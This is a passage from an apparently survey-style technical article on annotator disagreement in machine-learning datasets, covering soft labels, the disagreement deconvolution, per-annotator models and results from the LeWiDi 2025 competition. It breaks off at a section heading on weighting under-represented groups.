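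In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude from this work that the usual three to five annotators are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That is reasonable for tests of whether a model captures the range of opinion, but not for accuracy against majority labels. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for numerical ratings and found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible at a fixed budget. This isn't independent support, because the same four researchers wrote both papers and used similar simulations.

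Evidence from real ratings, however, favours rating more items over collecting more ratings for each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how reliably repeated studies rank the same systems. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents. The comparison included at most two ratings per document, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from much larger crowds. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that also favours more items, given particular assumptions about comparisons between two models and a large enough budget.

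*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to the rest. But its models predicted disagreement only moderately well, and they often underestimated it on items where annotators took opposing sides. A project that relied on such predictions could collect too few labels for those items.

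### The disagreement deconvolution

Even a model that predicts opinion perfectly may have to make a single decision, and either decision on the example comment would go against at least four of the ten annotators. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to measure how many people would agree with a model's decisions, without counting annotators' slips as disagreement.

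They compare each decision with every annotator's primary label, which is the one the annotator would give most often if they labelled the item many times. Suppose an annotator departs from their primary label with probability $f$. On a task with two labels, two separate answers will then differ with probability $r = 2f(1-f)$, which gives

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

Their main dataset contained 1.8 million online comments and about 100,000 cases where an annotator labelled the same comment again. On comments that 55–60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so $f$ is about 17.6%. At that rate, the 40% share for "toxic" in the ten-annotator example would become $(0.4-0.176)/(1-2\times0.176)$, or about 35%. Soft Dawid–Skene makes a similar correction but estimates errors by comparing annotators with one another. Gordon and colleagues compare each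 annotator's repeated labels where they can, so consistent disagreement with other annotators doesn't count as error.

The last step is to draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected distribution and score the model against all of them. The table shows the results for an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label, so it would get a perfect score in an ordinary test. ROC AUC is the probability that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5.

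| Task | Measure | Against all original labels | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The figures for photographs look too low. Wullschleger and colleagues put the average annotator's accuracy on CIFAR-10H at 95%. Majority labels must agree with annotators at least as often as the correct labels do, so their agreement should be at least 95%. The contrast between the word task and the credibility task is still large.

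On toxic comments, the imaginary classifier found only 49.4% of the corrected "toxic" labels, because about half of the annotators' stable "toxic" judgements were about comments that most annotators considered harmless. A real toxicity model's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 after the correction. The imaginary classifier scored 0.734, so most of the fall comes from disagreement between people, and predicting majority labels better would improve the model's score little.

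The imaginary classifier's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could achieve, by the same proof as for average agreement. Gordon and colleagues say the same of its ROC AUC of 0.734, but a model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could exceed that, because it would separate comments with a 6–4 vote from those with a 10–0 vote.

The corrected scores also depend on how researchers estimate $f$. When a dataset had no repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimated $f$ by predicting each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators. On the toxicity data, where they could also use repeated labels, switching to this method raised the ROC AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. The credibility figure of 62.6% is rough because it relies entirely on this less direct method and on only 50 articles.

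The correction was tested on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, with that person's most common answer treated as their primary label. It closed 27% of the gap between accuracy measured with single answers and accuracy measured with primary labels, and 36% of the same gap for ROC AUC, so most of the effect of people's inconsistency remained in the scores.

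## What is gained by keeping the full distribution of labels?

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, so developers can train them to predict the annotators' soft label instead of the majority label. For the example comment, the target for "toxic" is 0.4 with the soft label and 0 with the majority label. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which LeWiDi once used for scoring.

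| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 1.85 | 0.01 |

The loss is lowest with the soft label when the model predicts 40%, but with the majority label it keeps falling as the prediction approaches 0%, so training rewards the model for being certain about a comment on which annotators disagreed.

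Soft labels can help train a model even when each one is a poor estimate. Suppose the training data contain many similar comments, each of which 40% of a large pool of annotators would call toxic, and five annotators label each comment. The soft labels range from 0% to 100%, but they average 40%, and a model trained on all of them can learn roughly the right share. Majority voting would label only 31.7% of these comments toxic.

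Copying each comment once per label has the same effect on average, because the mean loss over the copies equals the soft-label loss.

### How much soft labels help

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three datasets. For each of the 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other. In POPQUORN, an average of 6.7 people rated the politeness of each of 3,700 texts on five levels. The third dataset was a selection of 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, including many of those that divided annotators. For each dataset, the researchers kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained a small classifier on its output, ten times with each kind of label.

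| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Reduction in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10H, hard images | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' distribution on all three datasets, but improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The average of the three reductions is about 20%.

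Another test was whether the models were more uncertain about the items that annotators disagreed on. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when everyone agrees and highest when every label is equally common. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and that of the annotators' labels more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.28, but the model still identified divisive items poorly.

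*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) also used ChaosNLI, but with a stronger model. It trained all of a language model that had already learned the task from other data. Soft labels reduced KL divergence by 40%, from 0.226 to 0.136, and raised the entropy correlation from 0.49 to 0.64. Accuracy was 77.8% with soft labels and 76.9% with majority labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy gain that Singh and colleagues found may therefore depend on using a weak classifier.

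In the broadest comparison, Kurniawan and colleagues tested 14 training methods on six datasets, including hate speech, moral judgements and legal problems. Soft labels outperformed majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. They did better in 50 of 52 combinations when the measure compared distributions, but in only 18 of 26 when it compared the model's top answer with the majority's. Training on separate copies of each item also outperformed majority labels in 68 combinations, and with a larger language model it did better than soft labels on two datasets. More complicated methods, including some that optimised the evaluation measures directly, rarely did better than these two.

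Some reported gains in accuracy rest on very little data. In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether a web page supports or opposes a claim, using labels from three annotators per page. With soft labels, the F1 score rose from 33.8 to 46.8 (out of 100) for one model and from 57.2 to 61.9 for a better one. But the test set had only 139 pages, so the better model's gain in accuracy was six more correct answers. They also removed every page without a majority label, and soft labels should matter most for those pages.

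### Why soft labels help

Soft labels may help only because they make models less confident. If so, label smoothing could give the same benefit without the full distribution, by moving a fixed share of probability away from the majority label on every item. With three classes and 30% smoothing, for example, the majority label always gets 80% and the other two get 10% each, whether the annotators were unanimous or nearly tied.

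Kohli tested five strengths of smoothing on ChaosNLI. The best reduced KL divergence to 0.175, achieving more than half of the improvement that soft labels gave. But smoothing never noticeably improved the entropy correlation, because it treats every item alike, whereas real soft labels help a model learn which items divide people. The heaviest smoothing did slightly better than soft labels on the third of items with the most disagreement (0.143 against 0.167) but much worse on the third with the least (0.265 against 0.121).

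The advantage also held for annotators whose labels were not used in training. When Kohli built soft labels from 80 annotators per item and tested against the other 20, KL divergence was 0.171 with soft labels and 0.212 with the best smoothing.

A model can also learn the annotators' distribution from hard labels, if they are redrawn often. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) gave a model a single hard label for each CIFAR-10H photograph, but drew a new one from the annotators' distribution on every pass through the data. With this method, a comment that four of ten annotators called toxic would be labelled "toxic" on about four passes in ten. Averaged over many draws, the loss equals the soft-label loss, and the results were nearly identical. Cross-entropy against the annotators' distribution was 0.505 with sampled labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with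 majority labels. When the researchers kept each draw for 50 passes, cross-entropy rose to 0.669.

When they gave each photograph the distribution of another photograph, accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing among ten classes. They conclude that what matters is the match between an item and its distribution. The test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the shuffle also labelled cats as lorries, which would make any training method fail. Kohli's comparison with smoothing is better evidence, because smoothing keeps the majority label and removes only the information about disagreement.

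Their results also show that accuracy alone is a weak reason to use soft labels. Mixup, a standard technique that trains on blends of two photographs, reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for soft labels. But mixup's predictions were further from the annotators' distribution.

Another possible explanation is that collecting more labels corrects mistakes in the original ones. If researchers compare new soft labels with a dataset's old hard labels, they can't tell whether the improvement comes from the corrections or from the record of disagreement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated these effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They recruited 480 people to relabel images of digits, about six per image. Some images were handwritten digits from MNIST, and others were synthetic blends of two digits. For each digit from 0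 to 9, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure".

The new majority label differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the synthetic ones. Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels, and tested them all against the new majority labels. The table gives the range of accuracy gains across the networks, in percentage points.

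| Test images | Original labels to new majority labels | New majority labels to soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, annotators divided | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, annotators divided | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting labels produced most of the gain on synthetic images with a clear answer, while soft labels produced most of it on divided images. Soft labels also helped on unanimous images. Majority voting and soft labeling give these images the same label, so that gain must come from the divided images in the training data. A plausible reason is that a majority label trains the network to treat a borderline 4 as a perfect 4, which distorts what it learns about clear 4s.

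The larger benefit was a closer match to the annotators' uncertainty. For the best of the three networks, training on soft labels instead of majority labels cut KL divergence on images that divided the annotators from 1.66 to 0.67 for handwritten digits and from 0.91 to 0.48 for synthetic ones. KL divergence barely changed on unanimous images. The images were tiny and the networks small, and many of the accuracy gains on handwritten digits were small compared with the variation between training runs. The study by Singh and colleagues doesn't have the relabelling problem, because both kinds of label came from the same annotators.

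### When items have few labels

Kohli also measured how the benefit depends on the number of annotators by drawing smaller groups from the 100 who labelled each item. Three annotators per item gave 81% of the reduction in KL divergence that 100 gave, but only 51% of the improvement in entropy correlation. With 20 annotators, the figures were 94% and 89%. A few labels give a fair idea of how common the leading answer is, but you need more labels to tell a divisive item from one where a single annotator happened to disagree. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the result doesn't show whether a project should spend its money on more labels per item or on more items.

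A simple correction is to add a small imaginary vote to every label. If three annotators all choose the same one of three labels, the raw soft label is 100%, 0% and 0%. Adding a third of a vote to each label changes this to 83%, 8% and 8%, which allows for a fourth annotator who might disagree. With ten annotators per item, the correction brought KL divergence almost to the level that Kohli obtained with 100 annotators and no correction.

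Sampling hard labels may also help. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested three ways of presenting the labels one at a time, with 5, 10, 25 or 50 labels per photograph, and all 12 combinations did better than soft labels. None of the differences remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, but five training runs per method were too few for any difference to remain significant.

Researchers can also ask each annotator for more information. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collected probabilities from six people per image and compared them with ordinary labels from 51. Pavlovic and colleagues used the labels "yes", "no" and "unsure" instead because people are often bad at estimating numerical probabilities.

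A project can also pool labels from similar items. *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues, 2023) introduced CrowdOpinion, which first groups items by their text, their label shares or a mixture of both, and gives every item the average label distribution of its group. It then trains a classifier on these distributions. If 20 similar comments have five labels each, the shares are estimated from 100 labels instead of five, which makes them much more precise, provided the comments divide people in the same way.

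The researchers tested this on six datasets of social media posts, five of which had about three to ten labels per post. Grouping posts by label shares alone, an older method, reduced KL divergence on all six. The reduction was large on one dataset of tweets about work (from 1.09 to 0.43) and tiny on Reddit comments with 28 possible emotions (from 2.01 to 1.99). Also using the text, which was CrowdOpinion's innovation, improved the results slightly on two datasets and worsened them on the other four. The effect on accuracy was mixed.

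Pooling can also erase a well-measured opinion. One Facebook post reported on the search for a child taken into the water, and 795 people had reacted with "sad". The model predicted 91% "sad" when the method grouped posts by label shares, but only 16.5% when the grouping also used the text. Pooling by text could likewise average away group B's objections to a comment containing a slur that only they recognise, if its wording resembles that of harmless comments.

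Subjective logic encodings, which Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, proposed, represent uncertainty about the shares themselves. They turn each annotator's label into a belief $b$ in each class and a remaining uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a comment is toxic has a belief of 0.8 in "toxic" and an uncertainty of 0.2. If the project considers this person 90% reliable, it reduces the belief to 0.72 and raises the uncertainty to 0.28. The method then adds up the evidence for each class $k$:

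$$\alpha_k = 1 + \sum_i \frac{2b_{ik}}{u_i}.$$

These totals define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible set of shares. Suppose the ten annotators are fully reliable and each has an uncertainty of 0.2. The totals are 33 for "toxic" and 49 for "not toxic", so the expected share for "toxic" is 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each has an uncertainty of 0.5, the totals are 9 and 13. The expected share is then about 41%, but the standard deviation is 10 points. An ordinary soft label would be 40% in both cases.

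If the project has no information about confidence or reliability, the method sets every uncertainty to zero and produces an ordinary soft label. It then treats a 40% share from five annotators as just as certain as one from 500, so the method doesn't by itself solve the problem of having few labels.

In simulations where annotators varied in reliability, the encodings recovered the true label with an average F1 score of 0.80, against 0.60 for both majority voting and vote shares. But the simulation supplied each annotator's reliability, which a real project would have to estimate. Removing unreliable annotators also narrowed the gap, to 0.87 against 0.84. Results were mixed on four real datasets, none of which contained confidence, reliability and disagreement together, so the method's main advantage remains untested on real labels. Estimating reliability from agreement with the consensus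 would also discount group B's evidence, as reliability weighting does.

### What a soft label leaves out

As the ten-annotator example showed, a soft label doesn't indicate whether dissent is scattered or comes from one united group. The difference affects what a project should do next, because clearer instructions may resolve confusion but won't settle a dispute about values.

Majority voting can also outvote the same annotators repeatedly. Suppose 40% of annotators call each of 100 comments toxic. If the dissenters are different people each time, everyone is outvoted on about 40 comments. If they are always the same people, they are outvoted on all 100 and everyone else on none. The soft labels are identical in both cases because they record only the share of annotators who chose each label. A model with a separate output for each annotator can preserve the difference. Muhumuza and colleagues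 compared such a model with a soft-label model on HateXplain.

An unbalanced pool of annotators also produces an unbalanced distribution. The 40% share in the example would be 57% if the two groups were the same size, and recruiting a thousand people in the original proportions would only measure the 40% more precisely. Correcting the soft label afterwards requires knowing who gave each label, because the balanced figure would still be 40% if the dissent had been spread evenly across both groups.

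Keeping the distribution can still make a model fairer. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) found that training methods that use annotators' disagreement improved fairness compared with majority labels, without any explicit correction for bias, but only in certain configurations.

Much of the benefit disappears if a moderation system turns the predicted distribution back into a yes-or-no decision. With two labels and a threshold of one half, a model that perfectly predicts the share of annotators who choose each label makes the same decisions as majority vote. It predicts 40% for the example comment, so the comment stays up and group B is still outvoted. A threshold of 30% would remove the comment, but it would also remove a comment that 30% of annotators had called toxic by mistake.

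The choice of threshold can also make soft labels look worse than hard ones. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) used hard labels that marked an emotion as present if any annotator chose it. Training on these gave the highest F1 score, while training on soft labels gave probabilities closer to the share of annotators who chose each emotion. If one annotator in three sees sadness in a text, the hard label is "yes", but a correct prediction of 33% becomes a "no" at a threshold of one half.

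## Can a model learn how each annotator would label?

A per-annotator model predicts the label that a particular person would give, even for items that person hasn't seen, so it can fill in the empty cells of the label table. In the ten-annotator example, a good model would predict "toxic" for members of group B and "not toxic" for most members of group A. Its predictions would show who disagrees with whom, which a soft label does not.

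### One output per annotator

A project could train a separate model for each annotator, but most people supply far too few labels for that. Researchers therefore usually let annotators share most of one model. A text encoder $f$ turns item $i$ into a list of numbers, $h_i = f(x_i)$, and each annotator $j$ has a small output layer, called a head, that turns those numbers into label probabilities. Training minimises

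$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\ p^{(j)}(y \mid x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the set of annotators who labelled item $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave it, and $\ell$ is a loss such as cross-entropy. Each label adjusts the shared encoder and the head of the person who gave it. Empty cells have no effect.

Xu and Jurgens describe an early version from 2013, in which Cohn and Specia treated annotators as separate but correlated tasks. In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran gave a language model one head per annotator and found that the model's uncertainty tracked how much people disagreed. Later studies often use their design as the standard per-annotator model.

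BERT, a widely used encoder, represents a text with 768 numbers, so a simple head for the six-point sarcasm scale still has 4,614 adjustable numbers to learn from only about 37 labels. A new annotator has no head until the project collects some of their labels and trains one.

### Annotator embeddings

Another design uses the same output layer for everyone and represents each annotator by a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The prediction depends on both the item and the annotator:

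$$p(y_{ij} \mid h_i, e_j) = \text{softmax}\big(\phi(h_i, e_j)\big).$$

Here $e_j$ is annotator $j$'s embedding, $\phi$ is a learned function that combines it with the text, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

Suppose the example comment contains a phrase that only group B objects to. A very simple model might score the comment for "toxic" as −1.8 plus 4 times the annotator's sensitivity to the phrase. If sensitivity is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, the scores are −1.8 and 2.2, which correspond to 14% and 90% probabilities of a "toxic" label. The model has to learn the phrase's meaning only once, and then needs one number per annotator to predict who will object.

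Sharing information between annotators makes embeddings practical for thousands of annotators with few labels each. Xu and Jurgens conclude that the most successful models in their survey do this while still allowing annotators to differ. But sharing also pulls the predictions for an unusual annotator with few labels towards those for everyone else.

### Clusters of annotators who agree

A project can also group like-minded annotators and model each group. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose a method that needs only anonymous annotator IDs:

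1. For each pair of annotators, measure agreement on the items that both labelled, using Cohen's kappa for single labels.
2. Subtract the agreement score from 1 to get a distance.
3. Use k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the annotators into clusters. The number of clusters is the smallest number of annotators who labelled any item, preferably an odd number.
4. Take a majority vote within each cluster on each item, and treat the result as if one annotator had given it.
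5. Train a model to predict each cluster's label.

In a dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, 11 annotators formed clusters of three, three and five. One annotator had supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, too few to train a good separate model. Clustering gives most annotators more data to share, but one cluster still had only 1,266 labelled items, while the others had 9,736 and 8,208.

The method discards disagreement within a cluster, and it can't measure the distance between two people who labelled no items in common. The final output also depends on how the clusters form, because Belay and colleagues take a majority vote over the clusters' predictions. With three clusters in the ten-annotator example, whichever of groups A and B the algorithm split in two would win 2–1, even though group B has only three of the ten annotators.

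### Language models shown an annotator's past labels

A large language model can predict an annotator's labels from examples in its prompt. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, built prompts that begin with a description of the task and the annotator's demographics. The prompts then list items this person has already labelled, with their answers and any explanations, and end with the new item. The model assigns a probability to each possible label. For a rating scale, the system predicts the median of this distribution, because the median minimises the expected distance from the true rating.

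They used the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. They trained it first on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary or are uncertain, then on prompts made from each competition dataset. A prompt could hold 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for an average of 16 past labels in the irony data and about 30 in the others.

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, ten of the annotator's past labels as examples instead of training it on them. They compared choosing examples similar to the new item with choosing examples that preserved the proportions in which the annotator used each label. Neither method was consistently better. Similar examples worked slightly better on irony, with an error of 29.4% against 30.0%.

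With prompts, a project can add a new annotator without retraining the model, but prediction is slow. Sorensen and Choi needed 23.5 hours on one high-end processor to predict the labels in the irony test set, though they had not optimised the system for speed.

### The 2025 competition

LeWiDi 2025 tested these approaches on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table gives the errors that Leonardelli and colleagues report for predicting individual annotators' labels. The figures for sarcasm and paraphrase are percentages of the scale's length.

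| System | Sarcasm (872 annotators) | Irony (506) | Paraphrase (4) | Inference (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL: trained language model, past labels in the prompt | 15.6% | 28.9% | 11.9% | 27.0% |
| DeMeVa: GPT-4o, past labels in the prompt | 17.2% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 22.8% |
| twinhter: smaller model trained on text–annotator pairs | 22.8% | 31.9% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| McMaster: smaller model with demographics | 21.3% | 31.1% | 19.9% | 34.3% |
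| Always the most frequent label | 23.9% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 34.5% |

Opt-ICL ranked first overall and DeMeVa second. On sarcasm, Opt-ICL's average error was about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for always guessing the most frequent rating. The smaller twinhter model won on the two datasets with four annotators, where it could learn from hundreds of labels per person. Those test sets contained only 50 items each, so the results on them are less certain.

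On irony, the winner predicted only about 27 more labels correctly per thousand than a baseline that gave the same answer every time. The baseline tied for second place, and only the winner did significantly better than it. Two lower-ranked teams that trained models with information about each annotator did worse than the baseline on both irony and sarcasm.

Part of the remaining error may be unavoidable. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. If the same were true of these irony labels, the formula from the disagreement deconvolution implies that people depart from their usual answer about 15% of the time. Even a model that correctly predicted everyone's usual answer would have an error of about 15%. That is still well below 28.9%, and newer language models may close some of the gap.

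Even the better systems missed some disagreements. Ignatev and colleagues found that their models often predicted unanimous answers on items that looked straightforward but had divided the annotators. In one exchange, someone recalls coins that went out of use long ago, and the reply is "How old are you?" Most annotators considered the reply ironic, although there is no obvious reason for irony in the first post.

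The models were better at copying individual annotators' habits. One annotator in the paraphrase data often gave a rating of 0 where the others gave negative ratings, and the models tended to reproduce this. They never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it.

The three top systems also built their soft labels from their predictions for individual annotators. But PromotionGo, which used no explicit information about annotators, tied for first place at predicting the irony soft labels, so a project that needs only the distribution of labels may not have to know who gave each one.

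### Past labels or demographics?

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered.

| Prompt | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15.6% | 28.9% | 11.9% | 27.0% |
| No demographics | 15.6% | 29.5% | 12.2% | 26.8% |
| Only one past label | 18.5% | 30.5% | 21.6% | 32.1% |

Removing demographics made a small but significant difference on irony and no significant difference on the other three datasets. Leaving only one past label in the prompt significantly increased the error on all four. On paraphrase, the error almost doubled, even though the prompt still contained the annotator's ID and the model had trained on that person's labels.

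Most of the system's advantage over the baseline came from learning things that apply to many annotators, such as which replies are sarcastic, rather than from knowing the individual. On sarcasm, the full system's error was 8.3 points lower than that of always guessing the most frequent rating, and it was still 5.4 points lower with only one past label. Without extra training, the same language model had an error of 33.6% on irony, worse than the baseline, even with a full set of past labels in the prompt.

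Some smaller models did gain from demographics. The McMaster team reported the largest improvements from nationality and ethnicity, and annotators' background information helped twinhter most on the datasets with few annotators. With only four annotators, a combination of age, gender and nationality may identify the person, so the model could be learning individual habits rather than anything about a group. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which language models trained with demographics seemed to rely more on signals specific to each annotator than on patterns that apply to other members of the group.

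The competition couldn't settle the question, because every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. Predicting a new annotator's labels from demographics alone is harder. Xu and Jurgens warn that when a model has little data about a group, its predictions may reflect stereotypes. A project that used such predictions in place of group B's labels could attribute views to people in group B that they don't hold.

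### Whose labels are hardest to predict?

A model can have a low average error and still make poor predictions for the people whose views majority voting discards. Lowmanstone and colleagues investigated this with 15 algorithms on their 46 datasets, all in English. The algorithms included simple averages, models with one head per annotator, and a general-purpose model for filling in tables. The researchers scored each algorithm on individual labels they had held back.

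They gave each annotator a disagreement score, which is the average share of other annotators who labelled the same item differently. They then compared annotators within each dataset using squared error divided by the square of the scale's range.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in error | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with other annotators | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 | below 0.0001 |
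| Items left unlabelled | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 | 0.158 |

On a scale from 1 to 6, an increase of 0.025 adds about 0.6 to the squared error. The result did not depend on any single family of algorithms.

Part of the explanation is that models tend to predict similar labels for everyone. If a model predicts a 40% chance of "toxic" for all ten annotators of the example comment, the squared error is 0.36 for those who chose "toxic" and 0.16 for the rest. The average is 0.36 for group B and 0.19 for group A. Complex methods can have this weakness too. On some datasets, predicting the average of an item's other labels did better than every more complex algorithm.

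But annotators can also have high disagreement scores because they click at random, and no model can predict random clicks. The study didn't separate these annotators from those with a consistent minority view, so the effect size doesn't show how badly the models predicted labels from groups like B. With enough labels, a model could in principle predict a consistent dissenter's labels as well as anyone else's.

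It is surprising that having labelled little had no significant effect, and this seems to conflict with the results of Sorensen and Choi. But they removed past labels from the prompt and measured the effect, while Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people who had chosen, or been asked, to label different amounts, and who may differ in other ways. Lowmanstone and colleagues' analysis also controlled for the number of test labels per annotator. People who labelled more tend to have more test labels, so this may have hidden some of the benefit of labelling more. The analysis included no language models prompted with past labels.

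Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. Their comparison of annotators within datasets doesn't test whether such guidelines would improve accuracy. Stricter guidelines would probably make labels easier to predict, but partly by removing the differences of opinion that a per-annotator model is meant to learn.

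### Clustering scored against majority labels

LeWiDi 2025 and Lowmanstone and colleagues scored predictions against each annotator's own labels. Belay and colleagues combined their models' predictions by majority vote and compared the result with the original majority label. Under that method, predicting group B's views perfectly would not improve a model's score on items where group B was outvoted.

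The experiments used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In 25 of these, the same annotators had labelled every item, so each annotator counted as a cluster and the algorithm wasn't needed. The table averages the results for the other 15. Scores are macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes), out of 100.

| Design | One output per annotator | One output per cluster |
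|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 51.8 | 61.4 |
| Shared model, one joint output layer | 54.9 | 65.0 |
| Shared encoder, separate heads | 57.2 | 64.1 |

A model trained on majority labels averaged 52.7. Training a separate model for each cluster of annotators worked better than training one for each annotator on 11 of the 15 datasets. Training three or five models also takes much less compute than training one for each of the 82 annotators in the largest emotion dataset.

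The comparison with majority labels is weaker than it looks, because some of the baseline models seem to have learned almost nothing. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, the baseline scored 23.5, while a model that always answered "negative" would score about 23.7. The baselines for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment (26.5) and English hate speech (47.4) also match what a model would score by always choosing the most common label. Without these three datasets, the advantage of clusters with separate heads falls from 11.4 points to 5.8. Belay and colleagues also give two baseline scores for Yorùbá sentiment, 51.9 and 21.9, and the lower one matches the score for always choosing the most common label.

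The study therefore gives some evidence that clustering helps a model predict the majority label. It doesn't show that clustering preserves minority views, which was the reason for modelling annotators separately.

### The HateXplain comparison

Muhumuza and colleagues also scored their models against majority labels. They trained three versions of BERT on HateXplain, the dataset whose highlighted words they used to study disagreement. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged the heads' probabilities to produce one answer.

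| | Majority labels | Soft labels | 106 heads, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence when wrong about "hate speech" versus "offensive" | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

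The last row covers posts that some annotators labelled "hate speech" and the rest "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues describe the model with 106 heads as more honest but not more accurate. They conclude that changing the training method can't fix unreliable labels, and recommend improving the annotation instead, for example with a graded scale of harm.

Lower confidence in wrong answers is useful if it leads a moderation system to send those posts to a person. But averaging tends to reduce confidence whenever the heads differ, and the comparison doesn't include confidence in correct answers. A model that was 50% confident about everything would do equally well on this measure.

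The fall in accuracy on disputed posts is also hard to interpret. It amounts to about 32 of 950 posts, and the reported significance tests compare each model's accuracy on unanimous and disputed posts, not different models' accuracy. More importantly, each test label comes from only three annotators. If 60% of all annotators would call a post "hate speech" and 40% "offensive", the test label would be "offensive" 35% of the time, and a model that correctly predicted the wider group's majority would then be marked wrong.

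A fairer test would compare each head's prediction with its own annotator's label. The comparison doesn't include this test, so the heads may have learned individual views that averaging removed. The collapse on "offensive" posts does show that the averaged model would be a poor replacement for one trained on majority labels if the goal is to reproduce those labels.

### Averaging pools the annotators again

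Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the heads can obscure minority predictions. In the ten-annotator example, suppose a model correctly learns that each member of group A has a 14% chance of calling the comment toxic and each member of group B has a 100% chance. The average over all ten is 40%, the same as the soft label, so at a threshold of one half the comment is still labeled non-toxic, contrary to group B's judgment.

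Averaging predictions can still help when only some annotators have labelled an item. If the project had drawn five of the ten at random to label the comment, there would have been about a one in twelve chance that all five came from group A. Their labels would then not show group B's objection. A model that had learned from group B's other labels could predict the missing ones, and the average would again be close to 40%.

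A project team can also use the individual predictions to estimate how a different set of people would decide, such as one with equal numbers from groups A and B. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds on this by letting the team choose whose predicted votes count.

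## How can under-represented groups be given more weight?

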